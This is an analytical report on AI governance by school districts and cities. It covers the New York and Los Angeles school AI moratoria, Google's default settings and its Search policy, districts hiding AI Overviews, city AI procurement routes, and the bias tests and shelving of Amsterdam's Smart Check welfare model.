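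The moratorium affects about 378,000 students, but teachers may still use AI on district devices. The district says the moratorium will last for the 2026–27 school year while it reviews safeguards, and the committee is to give the board its recommendations by the end of that year. The committee's chair does not expect the moratorium to be permanent. In November the district announced that it would survey parents, students and staff about how schools should use AI (Yu 2026, *LAUSD wants to hear from parents*).

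New York and Los Angeles both quietly reversed their ChatGPT bans. Reversing their current restrictions would be harder, because groups in both cities count them as victories, and Mills Rodrigo expects organized opposition to any retreat. The same movement is active elsewhere. In Chicago, about half the school board candidates signed a pledge before the November election to seek a three-year moratorium. The federal government has so far left the matter to districts. In an August letter, the US Department of Education warned against confusing school software with consumer technology but still described limits on devices as a local decision.

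### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys differ widely on how many districts have AI rules. In a 2026 survey by CoSN, an association of school technology officials, nearly 80% of district technology leaders reported having guidelines. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 18% of teachers reported formal guidance. In RAND's 2025 surveys, 45% of principals reported school or district policies or guidance on AI, and 34% of teachers reported a policy on AI and academic integrity.

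In February 2026, Washington, DC's Office of the State Superintendent of Education (OSSE), which does the work of a state education department, surveyed the city's 69 local education agencies (LEAs). These are the traditional school district and the organizations that run charter schools. According to OSSE's *The State of AI in District of Columbia LEAs* (2026), 45% had written AI guidance or policy for staff and 34% had it for students.

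| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSN, 2026 | District technology leaders | Guidelines | Nearly 80% |
| OSSE, February 2026 | Leaders of 39 local education agencies | Written guidance or policy for staff | 45% |
| OSSE, February 2026 | The same leaders | Written guidance or policy for students | 34% |
| RAND, 2025 | Principals | School or district policies or guidance | 45% |
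| RAND, 2025 | Teachers | Policy on AI and academic integrity | 34% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Teachers | Formal guidance | 18% |

These figures can all be accurate, because technology leaders may report guidelines they have written, while teachers report only what has reached the classroom. Suppose 80% of teachers work in districts that have guidelines, and no teacher elsewhere reports any. Gallup's 18% would then mean that only 22.5% of the teachers in those districts recognize what they have as formal guidance. Technology officials who answer such surveys probably come from districts with more staff and better organization than average, so 80% may be too high, and the true share of teachers who recognize the guidance could be higher than 22.5%.

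The wording differs too. "Guidelines" could include a page of advice on the district's website, while "formal guidance" suggests something closer to a rule. If a district's policy is to let each teacher decide, a teacher there might reasonably answer that there is no formal guidance.

Some surveys count districts and others count people. A survey in Washington, D.C., counts education agencies, so the traditional public school system carries the same weight as a charter organization with one campus. Only 39 of the 69 agencies answered, and 45% of those had AI rules for staff. The share among all 69 could be anywhere from about 25%, if none of the others had rules, to about 69%, if all of them did.

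Teachers' answers matter most in judging whether rules reach the classroom, and they are the lowest. There is a similar gap in training. The Center for Democracy and Technology found that 85% of teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year, but only about half had received any training or information about it from someone at their school (GovTech, *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up*, 2026).

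### Borrowed policies

A district's AI policy is weaker evidence of a local decision if someone else wrote it. Montana's school boards association supplies its members with standard language on AI. Ohio required every district to adopt an AI policy by July 1, 2026, and published a model for boards to use. An adoption rate near 100% in Ohio would show that boards obeyed the law. To find out how many made their own choices, a researcher would have to compare each policy with the model and count the changes.

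Britten found that only 19 of the 122 organizations in the sample (15.6%) referred to state guidance in their own documents, although 63% were in states that had published some. The 15.6% is a minimum for the states' influence, because a board can copy a state's model policy without crediting it. Britten also concluded that districts follow mandates much more reliably than advice, which suggests that Ohio's law will produce far more policies than guidance alone would have.

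Districts have good reason to borrow policies. Small districts have no lawyer who specializes in AI, and when OSSE asked Washington's agencies what support they wanted, they ranked model policies for classroom use first. Templates can let many districts share the cost of expertise while still making their own decisions, the arrangement that cost least in the worked example with three districts. This works only if the template leaves something to decide, such as which grades may use AI or who approves a new tool. Otherwise, a board that adopts the template has in effect adopted a state rule.

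Templates may also steer boards toward rules that are easy to write. Of the documents Britten collected, 65% were mainly for students, and only 22% addressed both students and staff. Yet in interviews, most of the districts Britten worked with reported that adults had caused the greater risks. Staff had uploaded copyrighted curricula to personal chatbot accounts and shared special education records without removing students' names. Washington's agencies were more likely to have rules for staff than for students, perhaps because OSSE asked about internal guidance as well as published handbooks, which make up most of Britten's collection.

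### Phones, home computers and homework

District rules are weakest on students' own devices. When Los Angeles announced its moratorium, it had no policy on students' AI use on devices the district does not own. The district can track AI use on a personal device only when the student is logged into a school account. In New York, critics of the March draft complained that it avoided many teachers' main question, what to do about students who use AI at home to write their assignments. Chalkbeat found little more on this in the September policy. Samuels replied that teachers have dealt with AI cheating for years and that schools will need parents' help.

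A ban on AI on school devices does more when students also can't use their phones during the school day. Los Angeles has banned phones all day, and New York State requires its schools to do the same, so students in either place should have little access to a chatbot during school hours. The two bans together matter most for work done in class. Students may still use a chatbot at home, so a teacher who wants to know whether they can write unaided now has a strong reason to assign the writing in class.

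A school district's AI rules may not cover after-school programs, which can fall outside its authority. New York's policy binds community organizations that teach during school hours. But after-school programs come under a separate city department or community organizations, so the school system can only offer their operators guidance.

Britten argues that banning AI on school networks but not on students' phones postpones the problem instead of governing it. That criticism is right about homework but too harsh about classrooms. Under a ban, a second grader who would have practiced reading with an AI tutor spends that time on something else, even if an older sibling has ChatGPT on a phone. Kelly Clancy, the New York parent who campaigned for the moratorium, calls it "a lazy argument" to give up on bans because AI is in everything.

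### Do policies change behavior?

There is very little direct evidence on whether school AI policies affect the classroom. Gallup's 2025 survey found that teachers in schools with an AI policy reported saving more time with AI than teachers in schools without one. Schools that write policies may have keener teachers, so the finding does not show that the policies caused the savings. It also covers only teachers' time, not student learning.

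A better test would compare schools where students had used AI heavily with schools where they had used it lightly, as Figlio and Özek did with phone activity. New York's unreleased survey might provide a rough baseline. Los Angeles could use its network and account records from last year, when older students still had access. Both cities have a year to do this, and the phone study suggests they should not expect much from the first year's scores.

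New York's pilots may produce a little evidence. Schools apply to take part, so participating classrooms will probably have more enthusiastic teachers than the rest. The tools also differ widely, and fifteen minutes a week of close reading in Quill is a very different experience from a semester-long project. If more schools apply than the city can accept, it could choose by lottery and compare the schools it accepted with those it turned away. Instead, it plans to review each application individually and is developing what it calls a "limited evaluation plan".

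The clearest evidence so far is about access. Los Angeles students who could open an approved chatbot on a district laptop last spring no longer can. New York's traffic-light system would have left decisions about access to thousands of teachers, but under the moratorium a single decision covers the whole city. It is still unknown whether students do more of their own thinking as a result.

### Differences by size and wealth

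Large districts can influence the products they use in ways small ones can't. New York could ask the vendors of 38 products to turn off features, and it has technology, legal and contracts staff to review new products. Plymouth High School's principal, by contrast, learned about Google's Gemini change from the news.

The decentralization theorem predicts that a single rule will tend to fit a large, varied district less well than local rules would. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, supports turning off the worst AI features but prefers that schools or communities decide, especially in big districts with many different needs. For any one New York school, a rule covering the city's roughly 900,000 students is a central rule. Some New York schools had written their own AI policies while they waited for the city, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC releases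 guidelines for AI in schools*. Where those policies allowed more than the moratorium does, the city's decision replaced a more local one. Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, criticized the ban because teachers were already using AI tools to give students faster feedback.

In a fall 2024 RAND survey of district leaders, 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts. Teachers with the least preparation will find it hardest to apply a rule that leaves decisions to them, so the same level 3 policy could lead to careful use in one district and guesswork in another.

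Bans also affect students unequally. A teenager with a laptop and a paid chatbot subscription at home loses access for a few hours a day, while one whose only computer belongs to the district may be able to use a chatbot only on a phone. The ban hurts that second student only if the chatbot was helping them learn rather than doing their work for them, and neither New York nor Los Angeles has measured which was happening.

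## Can a school district override its software vendor's defaults?

The moratoria in New York and Los Angeles work only if someone can turn the AI off, and the company that makes a product decides which features can be turned off. Google's decisions affect the most students. Chromebooks, the low-cost laptops that run its software, are in about 80% of US classrooms, according to a lawsuit described in ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). In 2026 Google argued publicly with several of the country's largest districts, mostly over a few lines of AI-generated text at the top of a search page.

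### The controls a district has

A district's technology staff manage its Google accounts through the Admin console, a website with settings for each service. They sort accounts into nested organizational units, with the whole district at the top and perhaps separate units below it for staff, high schools and elementary schools. Each unit inherits the settings of the unit above it unless an administrator overrides them. A district that wants Gemini only in its high schools can therefore turn it off for the whole district and on for the high school unit. Administrators can also create groups of accounts from different units, such as the students in a pilot program, and a group's setting overrides a unit's.

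School administrators can turn many services on or off. YouTube is off by default for K-12 accounts, and an administrator who has turned it on can turn it off again for everyone in a few clicks. In New York State, Ithaca City School District turned off Maps, Earth, Translate and YouTube browsing for students, who kept Gmail, Drive, Docs and Sheets. The district described this as a statewide change, required because Google had not met the standards for a data privacy agreement.

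Google also gives every account an age label. According to its help pages for administrators, K-12 accounts, including teachers', count as under 18 until the district marks them as adult. Districts can't override the limits on under-18 accounts. Students can watch YouTube if the district allows it, but they can't post videos or comments, and they can't use Blogger or Google Pay even if an administrator turns those services on. If staff mistakenly change an adult's label to under 18 and don't correct it within 30 days, Google starts deleting data the person created in services the label blocks.

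When Google introduced the age labels in 2021, 9to5Google reported that K-12 students would get the under-18 version of its services if their administrators had made no choice by September 1. But a district controls only which label an account has, and Google decides which features that label allows. Michigan Tech's *Google Workspace restrictions for minors* lists the Search Generative Experience, an early version of AI answers in Google Search, as entirely inaccessible to users under 18. Google's current help page lists its successor, AI Overviews, as available to under-18 school accounts in some countries. A student could therefore go from seeing no AI answers to seeing them without an administrator changing the label or any other setting.

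| Control | What the district decides | What Google decides |
|---|---|---|
| On/off switch | Which groups of accounts get a service | Which services and features have a switch |
| Age label | Which accounts belong to adults | What an under-18 account can do |
| Setting for a new feature | Whether to change it | Where it starts, and on what date |

A setting can also gain effects that nobody considered when choosing it. Suppose a district turned on Gemini Notebook in the spring so students could study from their own notes. The Gemini tab in Classroom comes with Notebook unless an administrator has turned the tab off, so when Google opened the tab to students of all ages in August, the district's students also got a chatbot in Classroom.

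### Why defaults persist

People tend to keep whatever option they start with. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. About 42% agreed when they had to opt in, and 82% stayed donors when they had to opt out. When people had to choose without a default, 79% agreed, so the opt-in default had kept many willing donors from agreeing.

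Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019). Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. For a yes-or-no choice, an effect of that size multiplies the odds of ending up with the option by about 3.4, using the standard conversion e^(πd/√3), where d is the effect in standard deviations.

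| Share with a feature if it starts off | Share if it starts on | Range implied by the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 40–53% |
| 50% | 77% | 72–82% |
| 80% | 93% | 91–95% |

If a fifth of districts would choose to turn on a student chatbot, nearly half would probably have it if the vendor turned it on by default. A default matters less when most districts want the feature anyway.

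These are averages, and the studies varied widely. Several found no significant effect, and two found that a default made people less likely to choose the preselected option. Most participants were also choosing for themselves, whereas a school technology director chooses for thousands of students and is paid to look at settings. Directors might therefore be less likely than the participants to accept a default, but when one director overlooks a setting, every student in the district gets the company's choice.

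Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had a larger effect when people saw them as recommendations or felt they already had the default option. Both could happen in schools. A principal may reasonably assume that a feature in a classroom product is suitable for classroom use, and turning a tool off is harder once teachers have planned lessons around it.

Overriding a default also takes staff time. Google's August notice about the Gemini tab came six days before the change, when many schools were preparing for a new year. Even a district that had seen the June announcement needed someone to work out how the change interacted with existing settings and decide whose permission to seek. A district that missed both would have seen the new tab appear without being asked for a decision.

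The difficulty of leaving Google matters most when a district dislikes something it can't switch off. Students' work is in Docs, teachers' assignments are in Classroom, and the laptops need Google accounts. A district has more leverage over Search than over the rest of Google's software, because it can change the search engine on its laptops without moving any of this work.

### What Google announced in November

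The August change drew complaints from Common Sense Media and others, and in September the two largest districts imposed their moratoria. Google replied on November 3. In *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026), Phillips, who runs Google's education business, announced new controls for Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search. All four would be off by default for K-12 students, and only a school administrator could turn them on. He said Google was making the changes after listening to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers.

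On its own, the option to turn off AI features was close to what the critics wanted. Jodi Carreon, who runs the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens, told NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026) that she was excited when she first read about it. But the features schools would lose included Search. Phillips told the New York Times that Search and AI were "deeply integrated", so students at a school that bans AI tools would lose Search and see a message that it was unavailable, according to *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026). Students would probably blame the principal, since the message would come from the school.

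Reports disagree about when this starts. LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* gives January, and other outlets give early 2027. In its post, Google promised only to "share more specifics with schools in the coming months" before the change. AFP's *Google To Turn Off its AI Tools For School Children By Default* (2026) reported that the new controls would start in the United States and then apply worldwide, and that Google had not set a date. Early 2027 is therefore the best available estimate, and January is unconfirmed.

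More importantly, the terms don't make clear whether a district can use Search without accepting Gemini. Each of the four products is off until someone turns it on, so a district might be able to turn on Search and leave Gemini off. Ross (2026), in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, an educator's analysis, reads the policy roughly this way. He thinks districts can control the services one by one, but may not be able to keep Search without the AI inside it. Phillips's remark about schools that ban "AI tools" could mean something broader, that a school has to accept Gemini as well. A district with a moratorium would have to tolerate AI answers above its search results on Ross's reading, or give students a chatbot on the broader one.

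Either way, the new default works differently from the ones in the experiments. A person who ignores an organ-donor form loses nothing that day, but if a district ignores Google's change, its students won't be able to search and teachers will complain within hours. So the meta-analysis is a reasonable guide for Gemini, which many districts will probably leave off, but a poor one for Search. Most administrators will turn Search on because their schools need it, and doing so will also turn on the AI answers.

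### Hiding the AI answers

Some districts had already found a way to keep Search but hide its AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above the ordinary links. *A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026) describes a search for "mitochondria" in which the overview supplies a diagram and a list of the cell structure's functions, with Wikipedia and the Encyclopedia Britannica as sources. The overview is part of the same web page as the links, so a filter that blocks whole sites can't remove it without also removing Search. A browser extension can hide just the overview because it edits the page on the student's computer after the page arrives.

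Fairfax County, Virginia, the country's ninth-largest district, built an extension of this kind months before the November announcement. So did Niles Community Schools, a small district in Michigan. Rubin reported in *Google Says Schools Can't Have Search Without AI* that Niles's technology director, Jim Tyler, posted its extension publicly early in 2026. The extension, Hide AI Overview, also removes AI Mode, a version of Search that answers in conversation. Tyler included the source code and instructions for installing it across a district through Google's Admin console and preventing students from turning it off. Any district can use it, though Rubin could not establish whether any other has.

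The instructions also include a warning that Google changes its search page frequently and that the extension may need repairs when it does. This is a serious weakness because the district has to keep checking that the part of the page it hid is still hidden, whereas it could generally forget about a setting it had turned off.

Districts can also pay someone else to do the checking. On November 4, the day after Google's announcement, the filtering company Securly said its product now blocked AI Overviews and AI Mode. Its chief executive, Tammy Wincup, told Rubin she was surprised by the size of the reaction, since her company had been "having to hack all of these pieces" for decades to make them suitable for schools. But a filtering company has its own defaults, as the blocking of the Trevor Project in Rockwood showed.

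The Los Angeles school district made the most visible use of blocking. Its chief information officer, Jack Kelanic, told a school board committee in November that the district had disabled AI Mode on students' devices at the start of the school year. It had not removed AI Overviews, and officials had resorted to telling students to ignore them. Members of Schools Beyond Screens LA spoke at the committee's meeting on Friday, November 13. The overviews were gone by the following Monday, according to *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026).

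The district did not announce the change. Activists asked parents for videos of their children's laptop screens, saw that the overviews were gone, and then got the district to confirm it. The district did not explain how it had removed them. Ortutay and colleagues think it probably used third-party software, and *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reports that it used a third-party app. The videos are better evidence than most districts can offer for their AI rules, because they show what students actually see. The change may not last, since Los Angeles called it a temporary suspension, and it applies only to school devices.

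### Looking for another search engine

New York, Los Angeles and Chicago were considering other search engines by November 18, according to a New York Times report that Rubin cites. In September, New York had promised to stop using any product whose AI the vendor could not switch off. If Google is right that it can't take the AI out of Search, that promise would seem to require New York to drop Search, unless officials decide that hiding the overviews counts as switching them off.

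Chicago's approved-software list and network filter work against a separate chatbot, which the district can leave off the list. They work less well against AI built into a search engine the district already allows, which may explain why Chicago is looking at replacements.

Ross points out that losing Google Search would not end online research. But a district would have to check any replacement's privacy practices, whether it works with the rest of the school's software, and its AI features, since switching might replace one company's AI answers with another's. None of the three districts had announced a replacement by early December.

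For a district that wants search results without AI answers, the choices under Google's new terms look like this:

| Choice | What students see | What it costs the district |
|---|---|---|
| Turn Search on as supplied | Links and AI answers | Its restriction on student AI |
| Turn Search on and hide the answers | Links | A filter or staff time, plus repairs when the page changes |
| Use another search engine | Depends on the engine | Vetting, retraining and perhaps poorer results |
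| Leave Google's default in place | A message that Search is unavailable | Google Search |

Kelanic told the Los Angeles committee that the district was not bound to Google's products if they no longer fit its priorities. Ortutay and colleagues reported that districts were also considering dropping Google's products entirely. A threat to change search engines is easy to believe, but a threat to give up Classroom, Docs and hundreds of thousands of laptops is much less credible, at least within a school year.

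### Congress and the courts

Several politicians took up the districts' complaint. On the day of the announcement, New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of using "its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools". Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to reverse the policy and reply by November 30. Markey said the policy put schools in an "impossible position" because they must either expose students to technology that may harm them or lose an important research tool.

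Three House Democrats, Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal, asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. In their letter, they argue that Google is using its dominance in search to get its tutoring tool into schools ahead of competitors. This resembles what antitrust law calls tying, in which a seller with power over one product makes customers take another to get it. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, which supports the lawmakers' argument that Google is dominant. They would still have to show that Search and its AI answers are two separate products, and Google claims that the two are integrated. Schools also pay nothing for Search, which makes the harm harder to measure. By early December, neither agency had announced an investigation in response.

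On December 1, parents from eight states filed a class action in federal court in Marshall, Texas. They are asking the court to order Google to "eliminate" Gemini from its education products, and they are not seeking money. Google said that it would review the claims and that it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms.

The parents are asking for much more than the districts did. New York and Los Angeles wanted to be able to turn AI off. An order to remove Gemini from Google's education products would also take it from districts that chose it, such as Miami-Dade, which had arranged to offer it to high school students. If the lawsuit succeeded in full, the court's rule would apply to every district, leaving them no more say than they had under Google's uniform default.

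### Could Google separate Search from AI?

Google defends itself by saying that AI is now so much a part of Search that it can't offer Search without it. It also says that schools asked to decide about AI, and that from 2027 nothing will start until they do. Rubin reports that some nonprofits that advocate responsible use of technology in schools agree with much of this. They think Google finally gave districts the off switch they had requested but explained it poorly.

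The districts object to the generated answers in Google Search, not to the machine learning that has ranked its links for years. Removing all machine learning might leave no usable search engine, but Google's own practice shows that Search can run without generated answers. Google once barred under-18 accounts from AI answers in Search altogether, and those accounts still don't get AI Overviews in every country. Extensions and filters also hide the answers while the links keep working. The technical claim is therefore hard to believe if it means that Google cannot provide a version of Search without AI answers, though Google may well have good commercial reasons not to, such as the expense of maintaining a separate version as Search becomes more conversational.

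Google also argues that its AI helps students learn. Along with the new controls, it announced that it would add Guided Learning, its step-by-step tutoring mode, to Search. *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that if a student pastes in a physics problem or asks for help with a book report, Search will give prompts to help the student work through it. The trial was to begin in selected US schools in November.

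The best evidence for Guided Learning is an eight-week randomized trial that Google DeepMind ran with Fab AI and Sierra Leone's education ministry, covering 1,763 junior secondary students in 12 schools in the country. Rojas reports that students who used Guided Learning in Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more in math than the control group, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that a typical year there adds only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations. The same gain would equal less time where students usually learn faster. Students who started with stronger math skills benefited most.

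Google reported early results from a half-day trial with more than 300 statistics students at the University of Tokyo. Scores rose 5.3 percentage points with ordinary online resources and 8.1 points when students had Guided Learning as well.

These are real gains, and they weaken Mamdani's complaint that only poor evidence supports AI in schools, although he was asking for research that no company had sponsored. But they don't justify tying AI to Search, because the trials tested a tutor that holds back the answer, while an AI Overview supplies one immediately. Even if the tutor works well, a school could adopt it without the summaries.

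Critics also question Google's motives. In *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026), one education technology critic said the policy made business sense as a way to force people to use AI but had no obvious educational justification. Kelly Gonez, a Los Angeles board member, called it an attempt to hold districts hostage and said the timing, two months after the moratoria, was "not coincidental". The moratoria probably did influence the policy, but that fits Google's account as well as hers, because a company responding to them might both offer an off switch and protect its most important product from it.

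Patricia Burch, a professor of education at the University of Southern California, thinks the dispute comes too late. She told Rubin that the decisions that matter happen when a company designs a product and when a district negotiates its contract. On that view, a switch offered in November is a small concession, because Google alone decided what it would control.

### How much influence did districts have?

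Districts could refuse Google's AI. An administrator could switch off the Gemini tab in August, and will be able to leave Gemini off after the new controls arrive. Districts can also refuse Search, but they would have to find a replacement.

Google's controls let a district give Gemini to some students and not others, but offered no satisfactory way to keep Search without the AI overviews. Los Angeles and Fairfax removed the overviews by working around those controls. This meets the test of influence, because a local decision changed what students would have seen under the vendor's default. Fairfax has kept its extension in use for months. Los Angeles has so far promised only a temporary block, and whether it lasts also depends on Google's web page and the blocking software.

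The moratoria's effect on Google's product is harder to judge. Google decided to switch student AI from on to off by default, and credited schools, among others, for the change. New York and Los Angeles together have around 1.4 million students, just under 1% of the more than 150 million who use Google's products in schools worldwide, according to the parents' lawsuit. Two customers that size would not normally have much bargaining power with Google, so the publicity around their moratoria probably mattered more than the threat of losing them. If Google goes ahead, the new default will also apply in countries whose districts never complained. By the start of December, Google had not changed its position on Search without AI, the issue the districts cared about most.

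A small district could have done much of this. Turning off Gemini takes the same few steps in Plymouth as in Los Angeles, and one of the extensions came from Niles. But a small district spends more staff time per student. If building and repairing an extension takes 100 hours a year, that is 6 minutes per student in a district of 1,000 and less than 4 seconds in a district of 100,000. If the small district could instead install Niles's extension and keep it current in 5 hours a year, it would spend 18 seconds per student. It would then depend on Tyler to keep fixing the extension, and he has his own district to look after.

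A small district could not have made Google change its default. A complaint from Niles would not have prompted a senator's letter, and its moratorium would not have made national news. Small districts are more likely to be heard when they act together, as Danish and Dutch schools did in their negotiations with Google. Otherwise, the November announcement will affect them more than anything they decide. If nobody in a district reads Google's notices, students will find that Search has stopped working, and whoever is called in to fix it will probably turn on whatever setting restores it.

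## How do cities buy AI, and what can they demand from sellers?

Patricia Burch thought the dispute with Google came too late. A city that buys AI through its normal purchasing process can dispute terms before it pays. It can describe what it wants, compare sellers and turn down those whose terms it dislikes. But much of the AI that cities use never goes through this process, and cities that follow it often don't get what they ask for.

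### A conventional purchase

Cities buy AI under the same purchasing rules they use for school buses. A large purchase usually begins with a request for proposals (RFP), in which the city describes what it needs and companies reply with offers. The city has the most bargaining power at this point, because several companies still want the contract. If it is buying a chatbot for residents, it can ask bidders how often the chatbot gets local rules wrong, or exclude any company that trains its models on residents' messages.

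City employees then score the offers. A purchasing specialist showed Johnson and colleagues a past technology purchase in which ten employees gave each bidder 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to pick three finalists for live demonstrations. A scorecard like this can hide a serious weakness. If accuracy is one of ten criteria, a bidder that gets 15 points for accuracy and 10 on each of the other nine has a total of 105, and loses to a bidder that gets 3 for accuracy and 12 on each of the others, for a total of 111. A city that cares about accuracy does better to set a minimum level that every bidder must meet.

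The contract sets the price, the duration and what each side owes the other, such as who pays if a resident sues over biased software. All seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had their own standard terms for technology, including data security and the city's ownership of its data. Sellers have standard terms too. One city struggling to reach its supplier found that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

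Cities usually have to sign before they can use the software, so they negotiate when they know least about how it behaves. Three employees told Johnson and colleagues that they regretted terms they had agreed to, because the harm appeared only once the system was running. Renewal gives the city another chance to ask for changes, or to leave without breaking a contract, but many cities never renegotiate.

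### Routes that skip the process

Johnson and colleagues concluded that most AI reaches cities without competitive bidding. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), their companion guide for officials, adds an easily overlooked route, in which a contractor hired for some other job uses AI to do it.

| Route | How the AI gets in | What the city gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchase | An employee pays with a city purchasing card, below a dollar limit | Competition, negotiation and often any review |
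| Free tool or trial | An employee accepts the company's online terms | Negotiation, and sometimes control of the data |
| Donation | A company, foundation or university gives the city software | Competition, and the scrutiny that spending attracts |
| Cooperative contract | The city uses a contract that another government negotiated | Much of its chance to add its own terms |
| New feature | A company adds AI to software the city already has | The decision whether to buy AI at all |
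| Contractor's tools | A firm hired for other work uses AI to do it | Possibly any knowledge that AI is involved |

Cities set dollar limits for reviewing purchases because they treat expensive projects as the riskiest, but price is a poor guide to the risk of AI. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software for free, and one city in the study ran a generative AI pilot for $5. Substantial software can also fall below the limits. An official in another city said his office saw little of what was bought for less than a five-figure sum. One of the seven cities in the study closes this gap by sending anything involving a company through a central review, including gifts, which still need a contract and a description of the work.

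Cooperative contracts are more defensible because another government has already held a competition. They save small cities the work of running their own, and a city can keep some control. In one 2026 cooperative purchase, the City of San Antonio (2026) agreed to pay the software reseller SHI Government Solutions $37,044 for a year, with four one-year renewals that would bring the total to just under $200,000. Money for each later year depends on the council approving that year's budget, so the city can stop every year. Cities tend to lose the chance to add AI clauses, however, because those that join an existing contract often do not reopen it.

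### Who can say no

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where available. Eleven of the employees worked in information technology (IT) and five in innovation offices. All seven cities already used AI from outside suppliers, and five of the cities had no capacity to build their own.

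The employees' power to stop a purchase varied widely. One official, whom the researchers call Rebecca, rejected a product after the company told her that basic facts about its model's performance were "proprietary". She could do this because her city required an AI review before a purchase. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the company had failed to meet the city's standards.

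Refusals like the one Rebecca met were common. Companies would not tell cities whether they would train models on city data, whether their training data included copyrighted material, or how accuracy varied between demographic groups. Some would not hand over data they had collected on the city's own residents or employees. Other companies cooperated. One that sold autonomous drones disclosed the settings in which they were inaccurate, and the city wrote rules against using them there.

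Some cities did not know what to ask sellers, and others could not judge the answers they got. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk that it would give people false information. A privacy manager said her department requests a statistic such as R-squared, which measures how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but cannot tell whether the number is good.

Three cities had already changed their purchasing to deal with AI, usually by adding questions to the request for proposals and clauses to the contract. Many of these additions were borrowed from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. They don't cover free tools or tools bought with a purchasing card, so three cities also created a separate AI review for these cases. In one city, the review is part of an online system that handles all the city's purchases, and an analyst there was fairly confident of catching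 any AI. In other cities, IT staff often heard about a purchase only after a formal competition had begun.

Johnson and colleagues' interviews show how AI purchases can go wrong, but not how often. They did not count purchases, so their conclusion that most AI avoids competitive bidding is a judgment based on what employees told them. They found participants through personal contacts, which favored large cities. Ten of the 19 worked in cities of more than 500,000 people and only three in cities under 200,000, although most American local governments serve populations that small. They interviewed no companies, and frustrated employees may remember the uncooperative ones best. They also spoke to officials who were handling their first AI purchases, so some of the cities have probably improved since.

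### San Antonio's pilots

A pilot lets a city see how a product performs before committing to it. For seven years, Emily Royall led a San Antonio team that piloted nearly 30 products, including AI-powered cameras, chatbots for residents and generative AI tools for purchasing staff. In *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, Royall (2025) called the results sobering. Image classifiers trained on closed campuses in the Midwest often failed on San Antonio's streets. Many products connected poorly or insecurely to other software, and their decisions were hard to explain.

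The pilots kept San Antonio from buying products that did not work there, which a sales demonstration would not have done, but they did much less to change what companies offered. Royall's team wrote requirements based on its tests into the city's larger purchases, but found that it lacked the market leverage to succeed. San Antonio is one of the ten largest cities in the United States, so most others would presumably do worse alone. Axios' *How the city of San Antonio is using AI* (2025) reported that by October 2025 city employees were using Microsoft's Copilot and several departments were running experiments, but the city planned no major new AI projects soon.

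Royall ran the program and described it in an opinion piece that gives no pass rate or list of products. The piece is good evidence that vendors' test results may not carry over to a new city, but weaker evidence of how many products fail.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built its own model, Smart Check, so no company could withhold the information the city needed to test it. The city wanted it to screen welfare applications and flag those worth investigating, a job caseworkers did by hand. It hoped to conduct fewer investigations, raise the proportion that were justified, and avoid bias. A wrong flag could distress applicants, because investigators may demand their bank statements, summon them and visit their homes.

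Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests. The model scored each application on 15 pieces of information, none of which stated the applicant's gender or ethnic background, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city first ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. These were the results by citizenship:

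| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth. This happened because the groups differed in the share of applicants with nothing to investigate, which was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch ones (the second row of the table divided by the third). When these shares differ, an imperfect model generally cannot treat both groups equally on every measure. The shares may also be biased, since they rest on human judgments that the city admitted were subjective. Amsterdam had to choose a measure,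 and it chose the second because it believed each group should bear an equal share of unjustified investigations.

Engineers then retrained the model. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones, and they did the reverse for applications with nothing wrong. In tests, this nearly closed the gap they were targeting. From June to August 2023, the city used the new model on every incoming application, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found a problem hardly changed. Amsterdam shelved the model in late November.

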